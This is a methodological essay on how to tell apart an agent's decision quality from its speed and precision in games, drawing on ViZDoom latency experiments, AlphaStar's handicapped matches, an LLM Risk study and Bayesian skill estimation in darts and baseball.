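Even a well-matched pair of scores shows only how much waiting hurts this agent's performance, not whether its decisions are good. To judge the decisions, the experimenter needs another player whose decisions can serve as a standard and who waits as long as the agent does.

### Making a reference player wait

Shin and colleagues built such a player in ViZDoom, where they had trained a small program to imitate a scripted teacher. In the scene they used most, a player with 26 bullets fends off enemies. The teacher reads the enemies' exact coordinates, turns towards the nearest one and fires when its aim is close enough. The trained program typically takes about 2 milliseconds to choose an action. The game advances one tick every 28.6 milliseconds, or 35 times a second, whether or not the player has chosen a new action. If it hasn't, the game repeats the last one, so a player that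 was turning keeps turning and may swing past the target.

Three players took part:

- T0 is the teacher with no added delay.
- S is the same teacher, but before each decision it sends a request to the server that runs the trained program, waits for the answer and discards it. It then acts by its own rules.
- D is the trained program.

S is the latency-matched control. It decides like T0 and waits like D. Let a be the share of a player's shots that hit. Adding and subtracting a(S) splits the gap between the teacher and the program in two:

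a(T0) − a(D) = [a(T0) − a(S)] + [a(S) − a(D)]

The first bracket is the time component, the loss from late decisions, and the second is the quality component, the loss from worse decisions.

In the first full study, T0 hit 95.5 per cent of its shots, S hit 86.8 per cent and D hit 80.0 per cent. The time component is 95.5 − 86.8 = 8.7 percentage points and the quality component is 86.8 − 80.0 = 6.8, which together make up the whole gap of 15.5 points. A developer who knew only the total could not tell whether to make the program faster or train it better. The split suggests that a program with the teacher's judgement and its present speed would hit about 87 per cent.

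These figures do not establish that time mattered more than quality, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap widely (6.6 to 10.9 points for time and 4.5 to 8.8 for quality). After three pairs of runs, time seemed to account for about three quarters of the gap, but that did not hold after two more pairs. The order also reverses when the measure is hits per game instead of accuracy, with a time component of 2.5 and a quality component of 3.3.

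The method also requires S and D to have similar delays. To check this, Shin and colleagues compared the two players' shares of ticks without a new decision. They wanted the ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25, but it was 1.59 in one of the five pairs and 0.62 in another. They kept and flagged these two pairs, then designed further studies to control the delays better.

### What changes the two components

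The most surprising result came when Shin and colleagues repeated their Windows desktop test on a Linux workstation, using the same program and seeds. The last row of the table comes from a separate test in which they imposed the delays themselves. All figures are percentage points of hit accuracy, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Study | Distinct games | Time component | Quality component |
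|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Windows | 18 | 8.7 (6.6 to 10.9) | 6.8 (4.5 to 8.8) |
| Repeat with new seeds, Windows | 56 | 6.5 (4.6 to 8.3) | 6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) |
| Same seeds as the repeat, Linux | 56 | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.0) | 5.6 (3.7 to 7.5) |
| Imposed delays, Linux | 100 | 9.8 (8.5 to 11.2) | 5.8 (4.0 to 7.5) |

The time component disappeared on the Linux machine. The waiting players missed less than 0.1 per cent of ticks on Linux, compared with 7 to 9 per cent on the Windows machine in the repeat. The program's typical decision time in a game stayed between 1.8 and 2.3 milliseconds on Linux but ranged from 2.4 to 21.2 milliseconds on Windows. The measured loss from waiting therefore depended on both the program and the computer. Someone who had tested only on Windows might have tried to speed up a program that was already fast enough.

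Running several games at once on the same machine causes similar trouble. When Shin and colleagues ran three copies of the waiting teacher together on the Windows computer, each missed about 83 per cent of ticks and hit only 53 to 58 per cent of its shots. They had reserved separate processor cores for each copy and did not establish whether this or the shared load caused the problem. Results also drift between sessions. The same trained program hit 80.0 per cent of its shots in one session and 83.8 per cent in another, on the same 18 games. An experimenter should therefore alternate the players on one machine, and run one game at a time unless a check shows that parallel games don't change the timing.

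Two players can miss the same share of ticks but have different delays, because one may miss ten in a row during a fight while the other misses ten scattered ones. In the study with imposed delays, each player had to wait a preset number of ticks after every decision. Shin and colleagues took these waits from recordings of the trained program on the Windows machine and applied the same schedule to the teacher and the program. The actual wait matched the schedule in 99.9 per cent of decisions. The quality component was 5.8 points, close to the earlier estimates, so imperfect matching probably didn't create it.

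But it may have distorted the size. Shin and colleagues also rebuilt the timing in a version of the game that they could advance step by step. On 29 games, the quality component was 7.1 points when the teacher and the program had identical delays, and 4.4 when only their shares of missed ticks were similar. The intervals are wide, but the first split may have counted some of the quality component as time.

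If the quality component measures decisions, better training should reduce it. Shin and colleagues let the program play, recorded what the teacher would have done in each situation the program reached, and retrained it on these examples. This cut the quality component from 8.6 to 4.5 points in one study, and from 6.3 to 3.7 in the 56-game Windows repeat. The time component could not change, because it compares the teacher only with itself. As a control, they trained another copy on the same number of extra examples from the teacher's own games. That copy hit 77.2 per cent of its shots, compared with 84.8 per cent for the copy retrained on situations from its own play, so more data alone does not explain the gain.

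#### A weaker teacher

The quality component depends on the teacher. In a second scene, the player earns points by advancing along a corridor towards a piece of armour. The teacher's script runs forward and sidesteps near enemies but never shoots, which Shin and colleagues knew was a poor way to play. On the Linux machine, the trained program scored 4.6 points more than the waiting teacher, so the quality component was −4.6. The program's decisions were better than this script's, but not good by any absolute standard.

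The time component can be negative too. On the Windows machine, the waiting teacher scored 12.1 points more in the corridor than the teacher without a delay. The interval for that difference, −0.6 to 25.7 points, narrowly includes zero. The game repeats the last action during a wait, and a repeated step forward keeps earning points. On the Linux machine, the two teachers played identical games, so the component was zero.

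#### A deadline

In Doom a late decision usually reduces accuracy slightly, but in other tasks it may be worthless. Shin and colleagues tested this in a simulated factory, where each part on a conveyor belt reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera records it. If no decision has arrived by then, the part passes even if it is defective. The researchers added a range of delays to an exact teacher and to a trained program, and calculated the cost of the resulting errors.

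Adding up to 380 milliseconds of delay did not raise the teacher's cost per part. With no added delay, the program's cost was 0.84 per part higher than the teacher's because it made worse decisions. At delays of 400 milliseconds or more, both let every part through, at a cost of 7.52 per part. The quality component was then zero because neither player's decisions had any effect. Fast attacks in Super Smash Bros. Melee set a similar deadline. If a player can't react in time, how well they would have chosen between blocking and dodging makes no difference.

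Near a deadline, the average delay is a poor predictor of how many decisions will be late. With a steady added delay of 360 milliseconds, none of the teacher's decisions came too late, but about 30 per cent did when the delay varied by up to 50 milliseconds either side of that average.

When the factory's belt waited for each decision, a delay of 600 milliseconds hardly changed the program's cost per part, but the line handled only 60 parts a minute, compared with 250 when the belt kept moving. Pausing a game likewise lets a slow agent score well but makes the session longer.

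#### Rounding the delay to whole ticks

Some researchers neither run the game in real time nor ignore delay. They measure how long the agent takes and make the game repeat its previous action for the corresponding number of ticks. Shin and colleagues call this tick conversion. With a decision time of L milliseconds and a tick of Δ milliseconds, the number of repeated ticks is

⌈L/Δ⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a decision of 2 milliseconds and a tick of 28.6, the result is zero. Even the slowest tenth of the program's answers began at only about 16 milliseconds, so the rule predicted almost no loss. Under it the program hit 98.6 per cent of its shots. In real time, on the same 18 games, it hit 83.8 per cent, a loss of 14.8 points that the rule had missed.

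The rule counts the program's computing time, but not the ticks that pass because the computer is busy or a message is slow. It also rounds delays to whole ticks, so a gradual increase in delay takes effect in steps. Under tick conversion, the undelayed teacher hit 99.5 per cent of its shots, and a delay of 20 milliseconds made no difference. Delays of 30 and 50 milliseconds both lowered the figure to 87.8 per cent, because both round to one repeated tick. Anyone who plots win rate against delay this way may mistake the rounding for a real threshold.

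#### Counting distinct games

Different seeds produced identical games in several tests. One test's 200 seeds produced only 103 distinct games, the first study's 30 seeds produced 18, and the repeat's 100 seeds produced 56. If the copies were spread evenly, treating 30 seeds as 30 independent games would make the interval about a fifth too narrow. The number of copies can also vary between computers. In the corridor, 200 seeds produced 94 distinct games on the Windows machine and 200 on the Linux one. An experimenter therefore has to check for identical games on each machine before calculating the result's uncertainty.

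#### Where the method applies

The three-player comparison needs a reference player that can play with any delay. Shin and colleagues used simple scripts, which do the same thing however long they have waited. A trained agent used as the teacher might make worse decisions when slowed, as in a test-time ablation, and the time component would then include the effect of those decisions. But scripts never adapt to the delay. A player that anticipated its own delay could beat S, so the time component measures how much the delay hurts this teacher, which may be more than it would hurt a player that adapted. For a game such as StarCraft II, a script good enough to be the reference player would be hard to write.

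Hit accuracy differs from win rate, since a player could hit every shot and still lose by firing too seldom. Accuracy also misses some of what the program loses by reading a verbal description instead of coordinates. A teacher that had to work from the description killed about three fewer enemies per game, because it stopped firing when it had fewer than five bullets left. In a study of kills, some of the quality component would therefore be a loss of information. A study of win rates would have to test all three players against the same opponent pool, and it would usually need more games, because each game yields only one result.

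All the evidence also comes from one kind of trained program, in two Doom scenes and one factory simulation. The program has only about 266,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it learned only by imitation. The procedure could carry over to a large agent trained by self-play, but the roughly equal split between time and quality probably would not.

### Crossing decision-makers with execution levels

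T0, S and D fill three cells of a two-by-two grid. The rows are the decision-makers, the teacher and the program, and the columns are execution with and without delay. The missing cell is the program playing without delay. Filling it gives a crossed design, which shows how much delay lowers each player's win rate and how much the players' win rates differ with and without delay.

Shin and colleagues come close to such a grid in their step-by-step version of the game, where they artificially delayed both the teacher and the retrained program. The table gives the difference in hit accuracy from the undelayed teacher, in percentage points. The two figures for the delayed program follow from the others by subtraction.

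| Decision-maker | No missed ticks | 19.9% of ticks missed | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | −9.2 | 9.2 |
| Retrained program | −7.1 | −11.3 | 4.2 |
| Teacher's lead | 7.1 | 2.1 | |

The teacher's better decisions were worth 7.1 points without the delay and 2.1 with it. The delay hurt the teacher more than twice as much as it hurt the program, perhaps because a player that already misses more has fewer good shots to spoil. The 2.1 figure is more relevant to a developer who can't make the program faster, and the 7.1 figure to one who is about to move it to a better computer. The step-by-step version had reproduced real games accurately when players missed about 8 to 10 per cent of ticks, so the figures at 19.9 per cent are less certain.

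The same approach extends to any number of decision-makers and execution levels. Each combination should play the same opponents on the same maps and seeds, in alternating order. Three decision-makers at four levels of latency make twelve combinations, which at 400 games each is 4,800 games. A single figure can describe one decision-maker's advantage if its lead is about the same at every level; otherwise, the experimenter has to state the execution level at which each margin applies.

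The effect of a timing limit may also change from one scene to another. Shin and colleagues trained a separate copy of the program for each Doom scene, then made both copies hold each action for a few ticks after deciding. In the shooting scene, holding actions for two ticks cut accuracy from 87.1 to 28.3 per cent, probably because the program kept turning past its targets. In the corridor, holding them for four ticks raised the average score from 58.8 to 105.2. However, the two copies had also learned from different games, which may explain some of the difference.

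#### Billiards

Billiards suits a crossed design because a player can plan a shot at leisure before striking the ball. Archibald, Altman and Shoham (2010), in *Success, Strategy and Skill*, used a simulation that let them vary the planner's intelligence and the precision of execution separately. A simulated player chooses a shot, and the simulator adds random error before the cue hits the ball. They found that intelligent planning contributed most to a player's success when execution was imperfect.

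One plausible reason is that a player who never misses can clear the table by following a simple rule, such as always taking the nearest shot. A player who sometimes misses gains more from choosing shots that leave room for error. If the errors are large enough, even the best plan would seldom work. Comparing the planners only with perfect execution would therefore underestimate the value of planning for ordinary players.

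The experimenter also has to decide whether to give the planner the size of the error as an input. If the planner has this information, it can choose safer shots, so the comparison includes adaptation, as retraining under a limit does. Otherwise, it keeps choosing shots suited to a smaller error, as a frozen agent does in a test-time ablation.

#### Five models and two interfaces

The paused results in *GameWorld* contain another crossed comparison, this one of precision. Five models played the full benchmark through both interfaces, but only the mouse and keyboard interface requires the model to work out exact coordinates and keys.

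| Model | Mouse and keyboard | Named actions | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 39.3% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 33.6% | 35.4% | +1.8 |
| Seed-1.8 | 39.8% | 39.0% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 30.8% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 30.8% | 30.6% | −0.2 |

Switching the interface changed progress by less than two points, while the best and worst models were about nine points apart on either interface. Repeated runs of the two smaller Qwen models varied by 0.5 to 1.1 points (one standard deviation), so most of the interface differences could be chance. In these paused games, the choice of model clearly mattered more than whether the model worked out the key presses itself. But naming an action saves a model very little work when a game has only a few keys, so the result might not hold in a game that requires accurate clicking on small, moving units.

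#### Planning and execution in Risk

With language models, one model can also write the plan while another carries it out. Ekne (2026) did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, using Risk, a board game of conquest in which dice decide the battles. Four models played each game, each aiming to control 65 per cent of the territories. Every turn, a model had 90 seconds to write a plan and 90 seconds to carry it out.

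In the first 32 games, each model wrote and executed its own plans. In another 32, four models wrote the plans, and Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap, fast model, executed all of them.

| Planner's family | Wins when executing its own plans | Wins with Gemini 3 Flash executing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 8 |
| Claude | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi | 2 | 6 |

Gemini's large lead disappeared. Ekne calculates that four equally strong players would produce a split as uneven as the first about once or twice in 100,000 tries, and that the second split is consistent with equal strength. He concludes that much of the original spread came from the behaviour of the whole system, not from planning alone.

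The conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that Gemini won by mechanical skill. In this study, execution includes deciding where to place troops, which territories to attack and when to stop. Gemini made six or more conquests on 38.7 per cent of its turns in the first series, compared with 23 to 29 per cent for the others, and knowing when to press an attack is a large part of playing Risk well. Execution also includes answering within the time limit and in the required format, which are closer to mechanical skill. Giving the whole turn to Gemini 3 Flash made both the decisions and these more mechanical tasks the same for every planner at once.

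The OpenAI model also changed, from GPT-5.1 in the first series to GPT-5.5 in the second, so its planner and executor changed together. Thirty-two games are too few to show that the planners were equal, since eight wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 13 to 42 per cent. Because the four planners competed in the same games, each one's wins also depended on how the change of executor affected the other three. The two series would be easier to compare if every combination of planner and executor had played a fixed set of outside opponents.

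A smaller experiment in the same study tested three of the four combinations of planner and executor using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Of 15 games, Pro planning with Flash executing won 8, Pro doing both jobs won 4, and Flash doing both won 3. When Flash executed, the stronger planner won more games (8 to 3), and when Pro planned, the cheaper executor won more (8 to 4). But three equally strong players would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, and the experiment didn't test Flash planning with Pro executing.

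An experimenter could separate speed from judgement in Risk by leaving all the decisions with one model and varying only the time limit. If Gemini's lead over the other models were the same with 90 seconds a turn as with no limit, little of that lead would come from speed.

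## Matches against humans under a handicap

When programs play only one another, a weakness they share may never show. Human professionals provide an independent standard, because their records come from thousands of games that did not involve the agent. Human opponents also learn from one game to the next and try plans that no program met in training. But people tire, so the experimenter gets few games. They may also play badly against something unfamiliar, and a live audience can unsettle them or tempt the organisers to choose conditions that make a good show.

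If the handicap removes the agent's mechanical advantage, wins against people point to better decisions. That takes the right limits and enough games.

### Setting the limits

Someone has to choose the limits before the games that count. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted definition of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers. They chose the later AlphaStar's limits with professional players and Blizzard's staff. TLO, who approved those limits, was part of the project. He may have been right that the agent felt "very fair", but a player with no stake in the project would have been a better judge.

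Korzekwa expected professionals to find a good limit if they could watch or play against the agent, but was less confident that they could do so just by thinking about it. However, people who adjust the limits after seeing the results may keep adjusting them until their preferred side wins. They can avoid this by using practice games to set the limits and not changing them once the real games begin.

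Changing one limit at a time is best, because if an agent gets a camera and a tighter action cap together and then loses more often, nobody can tell which limit was responsible. The two may also affect each other. In AlphaStar's later interface, according to DeepMind, moving the camera used one of the 22 actions allowed in five seconds, so looking around took up a larger share of the agent's allowed actions under a tight cap than under a loose one. A crossed design, which tests the agent with each limit alone, with both and with neither, would separate the effects.

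Opponents also need to play the agent repeatedly. In a hypothetical case, an agent wins 90 per cent of its games against people who have never played it and 30 per cent against people who have played it ten times. The agent acts as fast in the eleventh game as in the first, so a decline like this usually indicates a weakness in its decisions. The exception is when opponents learn to exploit a mechanical limit, for example by attacking in two places when the agent can watch only one.

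### The handicap that makes the match even

The experimenter can look for the handicap at which each side wins half the games, instead of fixing a handicap and counting wins. If the handicap is a delay, it might start at zero, rise by 20 milliseconds after each game the agent wins and fall by 20 after each game it loses. The delay then settles around the value where wins and losses are equally frequent.

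The result is in milliseconds, so it can be compared with the opponent's own speed. In an invented example, an agent normally responds in 150 milliseconds and its opponents in 250. If the match is even with 200 milliseconds added, the agent is responding 100 milliseconds later than its opponents, so something else in its play must be better than theirs. If the match is even with only 50 added, the agent needs a 50-millisecond lead to keep up, so the rest of its play must be worse. The rest of its play includes precision and view as well as decisions, so to isolate decisions the experimenter must first reduce precision and view to the human level. The agent should also have trained with a range of delays, or the search may find the delay at which its play breaks down for lack of training.

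Finding the even point takes many games. A score of 10–10 is compatible with a true win rate from about 27 to 73 per cent. If each extra 100 milliseconds lowers the agent's win rate by 15 percentage points, the even handicap is uncertain by about 150 milliseconds in either direction, which is more than the 100-millisecond difference in the example. Narrowing the uncertainty to 50 milliseconds in either direction would take about 170 games, or 28 hours at ten minutes a game. The opponents would also be learning during that time, so the experimenter should repeat the early handicaps at the end to check whether the results have changed.

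### MaNa's win over the camera agent

In DeepMind's best-known handicapped match, a single game in January 2019, the StarCraft II professional MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar that had to move a camera to see the map. He had previously lost 5–0 to AlphaStar agents that saw the whole map. Trouble with the camera, short training, and a weakness that all the agents shared could each explain the prototype's loss.

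Korzekwa saw signs that the agent had trouble with the camera. It seemed less able than the earlier agents to handle events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its army. It also had to remember what was happening outside its view.

Short training is hard to separate from trouble with the camera, because an agent has to learn to use a camera. The prototype might have learned this if it had trained for as long as the agents that beat MaNa.

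If the cause was a shared weakness, MaNa had found it by the sixth game, which he won by harassment, small raids meant to do damage and distract the defender. The agent responded by managing its units badly. An agent learns to answer only the tactics that its training opponents use, and Korzekwa could not tell whether any of them had used harassment. Korzekwa's later observations make a shared weakness more plausible. In replays that players shared from that summer's Battle.net trial, agents that were probably AlphaStar walled themselves into their own bases, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with failing plans. Those agents came from a new round of training, so the replays suggest a general weakness but can't establish what the December agents would have done.

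One game can hardly distinguish these explanations, because a loss is likely under each of them. Suppose the agent would lose to MaNa 70 per cent of the time if the cause were trouble with the camera, 65 per cent if it were short training and 75 per cent if it were a lasting flaw. Someone who thought the three equally likely before the game would put them at 33, 31 and 36 per cent after the loss. The agent might also have lost without any of these problems. A player with a true win rate of only 55 per cent wins five games in a row about one time in twenty, so the earlier 5–0 result doesn't rule out an agent that would often have lost a sixth game.

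Further matches could have separated the explanations, because they predict different results:

| Match against MaNa | Trouble with the camera | Short training | Lasting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera agent with full training | Agent usually loses | Agent usually wins | Agent usually loses |
| Whole-map agent with half the training | Agent usually wins | Agent usually loses | Agent usually loses |
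| The five December agents again, now that MaNa knows the tactic | Agents usually win | Agents usually win | Agents usually lose |

The last of these would have required no new training, only more of MaNa's time.

### AlphaStar on Battle.net

DeepMind's second test against people was much larger. From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, with a camera and the tighter action cap. The service chose its opponents from players who had agreed to take part, as most did. For each of the three races, Vinyals and colleagues tested an agent trained only on human replays (30 games), one from the middle of training (60 games) and the final one (30 games).

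They calculated the final ratings from the results, using Blizzard's formula for the probability of a win:

P(win) ≈ Φ((r − r′)/568)

Here r and r′ are the two players' ratings, and Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to the given point. To check the method, they applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, compared with Battle.net's own average of 6,336 for him. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a game between AlphaStar and a player rated 6,336.

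| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Predicted chance of beating a player at TLO's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

These ratings put AlphaStar above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Each rating is uncertain by about 250 points in either direction, even assuming that all 30 opponents were AlphaStar's equals, which gives the most precise estimate. The gap between the Protoss and Terran ratings could therefore easily be due to chance.

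It is tempting to set these predictions beside the 5–0 win over TLO in December 2018 and conclude that the new limits had cost AlphaStar its superiority. But nearly everything else had changed too:

| | December 2018 | Battle.net, final agents |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map | Camera |
| Action limit | Looser | 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
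| Maps | One | Four |
| Training | Built on agents from earlier experiments | Began again from agents that imitated human replays |
| Opponents | Two professionals who knew they were playing a program | Players matched by rating, mostly unaware of it |

TLO had also been playing a race other than his usual one. The ratings are consistent with two explanations. The limits may have weakened AlphaStar a great deal while better training made up for some of the loss, or they may have weakened it only a little while the extra races and maps made the task harder.

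To measure how much the limits weakened the agent, DeepMind would have had to enter otherwise identical agents with and without them in the same trial. Thirty games each would not have been enough, because the difference between two ratings based on that many games is uncertain by about 360 points. DeepMind could have missed the effect even if the limits made the agent lose 74 per cent of games in a matchup that would otherwise have been even. An unlimited agent would also have been hard to hide because, as Korzekwa points out, opponents would probably have recognised one that played with the speed and accuracy of the December agents.

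The trial shows that an agent can reach Grandmaster, Battle.net's highest league, without seeing the whole map and with a stricter limit on its action rate than AlphaStar had in December. AlphaStar may not have got there by decisions alone, though, since Liu's analysis of the replays found that the final Protoss agent still issued more effective actions per minute than its opponents.

#### Anonymous opponents

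Anonymity helped make the ratings meaningful. People who don't know they are playing a program have no reason to try tricks against it or to feel they are representing humanity. But a player who meets an agent once, without knowing what it is, can't study it. Vinyals and colleagues say these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play."

The disguise was also imperfect. The test of the middle agents ended while their ratings were still rising, because players had identified them after 50 games. DeepMind spread the final agents' games over several accounts. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch streamer, became suspicious when an opponent who had clearly lost began lifting its buildings off the ground and dropping workers into his base to fight. After winning, Lowko watched the replay and saw that his opponent had never used control groups.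 Korzekwa had not known anyone to play at a high level without them. A determined player could have used replays like this one to prepare for a rematch.

DeepMind could have followed the blind trial with an open one, in which a few strong players played the same agent, under the same limits, as often as they liked. MaNa, who advised the project, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses." An open series would have shown whether he could win by exploiting them.

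### Grok 5 and T1

In November 2025, Elon Musk challenged T1, which had just won its third League of Legends world championship in a row, to a match against Grok 5. Under his proposed handicap, Grok 5 would see the game through a camera limited to human eyesight and would react and click no faster than a professional player. T1 replied, "We are ready, R U?" (lolnow.gg, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”*, 2025).

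T1's best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), later discussed the match on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* reports that Lee Sedol warned an unrestricted AI would be extremely dangerous for Faker, because people have a reaction delay and the AI does not. Faker answered that the two sides would limit reaction speed. He said the match would be pointless if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds, and that judgement and strategic movement should decide it.

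A limited search of English and Korean news in November 2026 found no report of a match between Grok 5 and T1, a date for one or a cancellation. Grok 5 was still unreleased. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November Musk predicted Grok 5 "should exceed" a rival company's model within "2 or 3 months". T1 lost in the semi-final of the 2026 world championship on 9 November, according to Báo Mới's *T1 kết thúc 3 năm thống trị Liên Minh Huyền Thoại* (2026), so a later match against T1 would not be against the reigning champions.

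International Business Times describes the limits as a way to make the AI rely on strategic understanding, and they would partly achieve this. Grok 5 would see the game through a camera instead of receiving the exact data that OpenAI Five had when it beat the world champions at Dota 2. The limits on reactions and clicks would rule out instant dodges and bursts of commands too fast for a human.

The program would still have several advantages. Human eyesight is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, so a player has to look away from a fight to read the small map in the corner of the screen. A program using a camera that is equally sharp everywhere can see both at once. A limit on the number of clicks doesn't affect their accuracy, and a program held to a professional's reaction time could still react that quickly every time, without human lapses. The reported terms also don't specify whether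 one copy of Grok 5 would control all five characters. If it did, the characters could act on a shared plan at once, while T1's players have to tell one another what they intend.

The limits could also leave Grok 5 slower than its opponents. The models in *GameWorld*'s real-time tests took more than two seconds per action. If Grok 5 were similarly slow, it could lose every fight despite excellent plans, and its defeat would be weak evidence about its decisions. A win would be stronger evidence, but only if the organisers had also limited its accuracy and field of view.

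The result of a single series would depend heavily on chance. A quarter of best-of-five series between equal teams would end 3–0. The organisers would learn more from a longer set of games in which the same version of Grok 5 played at several reaction times, in an order hidden from T1. They would also need to let T1 practise against Grok 5 beforehand and publish a log of when each event appeared on the monitor and when each click took effect.

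## Scoring decisions and execution from recorded actions

Outsiders usually can't slow an agent down, retrain it or arrange a match against it. With only the records of its games, they can still score each action twice, once for the choice and once for how it turned out.

Both scores need an evaluator, such as a simulation or another program, that estimates what each available action is worth. Let V* be the expected value of the best available action, Q(a) the expected value of the action the player chose, and r the value of the position that resulted. Then

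V* − r = [V* − Q(a)] + [Q(a) − r]

The first bracket is the decision loss and the second is the execution loss. In an invented billiards example, the best available shot gives the player a 0.60 chance of winning the game. The player tries a shot that gives a 0.50 chance, and the balls stop in a position that gives a 0.30 chance. The decision loss is 0.10, and the execution loss, which includes luck, is 0.20.

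Good players sometimes miss, so a single execution loss is weak evidence of skill. If results vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of 0.25, the average loss over n shots has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.49/√n. That is 0.49 for one shot, 0.10 for 25 shots and 0.05 for 100. Measuring the average to within 0.01 would take about 2,400 shots.

Average execution loss measures skill only if the evaluator values each shot at what it is worth to a reference player, such as an average professional. If the evaluator instead uses the shot's value to the player being scored, misses included, good and bad results cancel in the long run and the average loss is zero, however clumsy the player. If a shot is worth 0.50 to the professional and 0.46 to this player, and the measured loss is 0.20, then 0.04 of that loss is execution and the other 0.16 is bad luck. Finding the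 0.46 requires an estimate of how large the player's errors usually are.

### Inferring the target and the error together

If a program's log records the target it chose, anyone with the log can measure the program's errors directly. A replay, or a recording of a human opponent, shows only where the shot went. In *Execution Skill Estimation*, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2018) asked whether an observer could still estimate σ, the standard deviation of a player's error, without knowing the target.

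A poor choice of target looks like an unsteady hand. Suppose a darts player's hand adds an error of 20 mm, and their aiming points scatter around the best one with a standard deviation of 30 mm. The throws will have a spread of √(20² + 30²) = 36 mm, and an observer who assumes the player always aims at the best point will judge the hand nearly twice as unsteady as it is. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera point out that if the player aims completely at random, an observer cannot tell from the throws alone how much of the scatter comes from the hand.

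They therefore began with simulated players who always chose the best target for their own σ. The game was one-dimensional darts, in which a player throws at a line and scores a point for hitting certain stretches of it. For each candidate σ, they calculated the average score such a player should get, and then found the σ that matched the observed average. The estimates approached the true σ slowly over 5,000 throws, because each score is a single noisy sample.

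Where a dart lands is more informative than what it scores. In *Bayesian Execution Skill Estimation* (2019), Archibald and Nieves-Rivera considered the targets a player might choose and calculated, for each candidate σ, how likely a throw at each target was to land where the dart did. After every throw, they raised the probability of the σ values that explained it well and lowered the others. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this method needed roughly a hundredth as many throws as the score-based one.

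They also tested it on simulated eight-ball, where CueCard, an earlier champion program, played with six levels of error in its shot direction. The likely targets came from geometry, such as the angles that would send a ball into a pocket directly or off a cushion. The estimates often distinguished the six versions in fewer than 50 shots, or about four or five games.

Estimates were far less accurate for a much weaker planner, which tried random directions and kept the one that pocketed a ball most often. They ranked its versions correctly but clustered in the middle of the range, so the most precise version looked much less precise than it was. This planner won only 2.6 per cent of its games against a CueCard with the same error, while CueCard won 42 per cent against a copy of itself even when its own error was 50 per cent larger (0.1875 degrees against 0.125). Someone who looked only at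 the estimates might have blamed poor execution for losses that came from the weak planner's choice of shots.

#### Adding decision skill to the estimate

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, dealt with this by estimating both skills at once. They gave each candidate player an error size σ and a decision skill λ, and updated the probability of every pair after each throw x:

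P(σ, λ | x) ∝ P(σ, λ) Σₜ P(t | σ, λ) P(x | t, σ)

The sum runs over the possible targets t. The chance of choosing a target, P(t | σ, λ), is proportional to e^(λV(t, σ)), where V(t, σ) is the expected score from aiming at t with an error of σ. A player with λ = 0 aims at random, and one with a very large λ almost always picks the best target. Precision and target choice affect where the throws land in different ways. A precise player who chooses carelessly will hit narrow, valuable areas more often than chance, and the density of throws will drop sharply at the edges of those areas. The drop is more gradual for a less precise player.

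The next table covers a two-dimensional version of the game, played on a dartboard of 170 mm radius with the numbers reshuffled before every throw. It gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimate of σ after 1,000 throws, calculated from the published mean squared errors. The true σ ranged from about 3 to 150 mm.

| How the player chooses targets | From scores alone | From landing points, assuming good targets | Both skills together |
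|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best | 4 mm | 6 mm | 5 mm |
| Better targets more often | 26 mm | 31 mm | 6 mm |
| Either the best or a random one | 20 mm | 26 mm | 7 mm |
| Deliberately far from the best | 26 mm | 48 mm | 15 mm |

All three methods work for a player who chooses perfectly, but only the joint estimate stays accurate when the player chooses poorly. The last player gave up some of its score to hide its precision, and partly succeeded. A simpler version of the joint estimate, which kept separate probabilities for σ and λ, was typically off by 26 mm for the second kind of player. An observer therefore has to track which combinations of the two skills fit the throws.

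The estimates of decision skill were much worse. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera measured this skill on a scale where random aiming is 0 per cent and perfect aiming is 100. For the second kind of player, the typical error was 35 percentage points on the shuffled board, 24 in one-dimensional darts, and only 9 in a countdown game, where the player starts at 201 and has to finish on exactly zero. On the shuffled board, when σ was above about 100 mm, the estimates did not even rank players correctly.

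Large execution errors make it harder to judge a player's decisions from recorded actions. When a precise program plays a less precise human, the same log therefore gives a better estimate of the program's decision skill than of the human's. The harm to the analysis is limited because most targets have similar expected scores when execution error is large, so a poor choice lowers the expected score less.

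#### Baseball pitchers

For a test on people, Archibald and Nieves-Rivera chose the ten major-league pitchers who allowed the fewest walks per inning in 2021 and the ten who allowed the most. (A pitcher allows a walk by missing the target area too often.) The records include where each pitch went but not where the pitcher aimed. A separate model supplied the value of each possible pitch location against each batter.

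Although the joint method had no information about walks, it rated all ten pitchers in the first group as more precise than all ten in the second. It estimated typical errors of 0.64 to 0.73 feet for the first group and 0.75 to 0.97 feet for the second. Comparing the two extremes made this an easy test, but the result is still encouraging.

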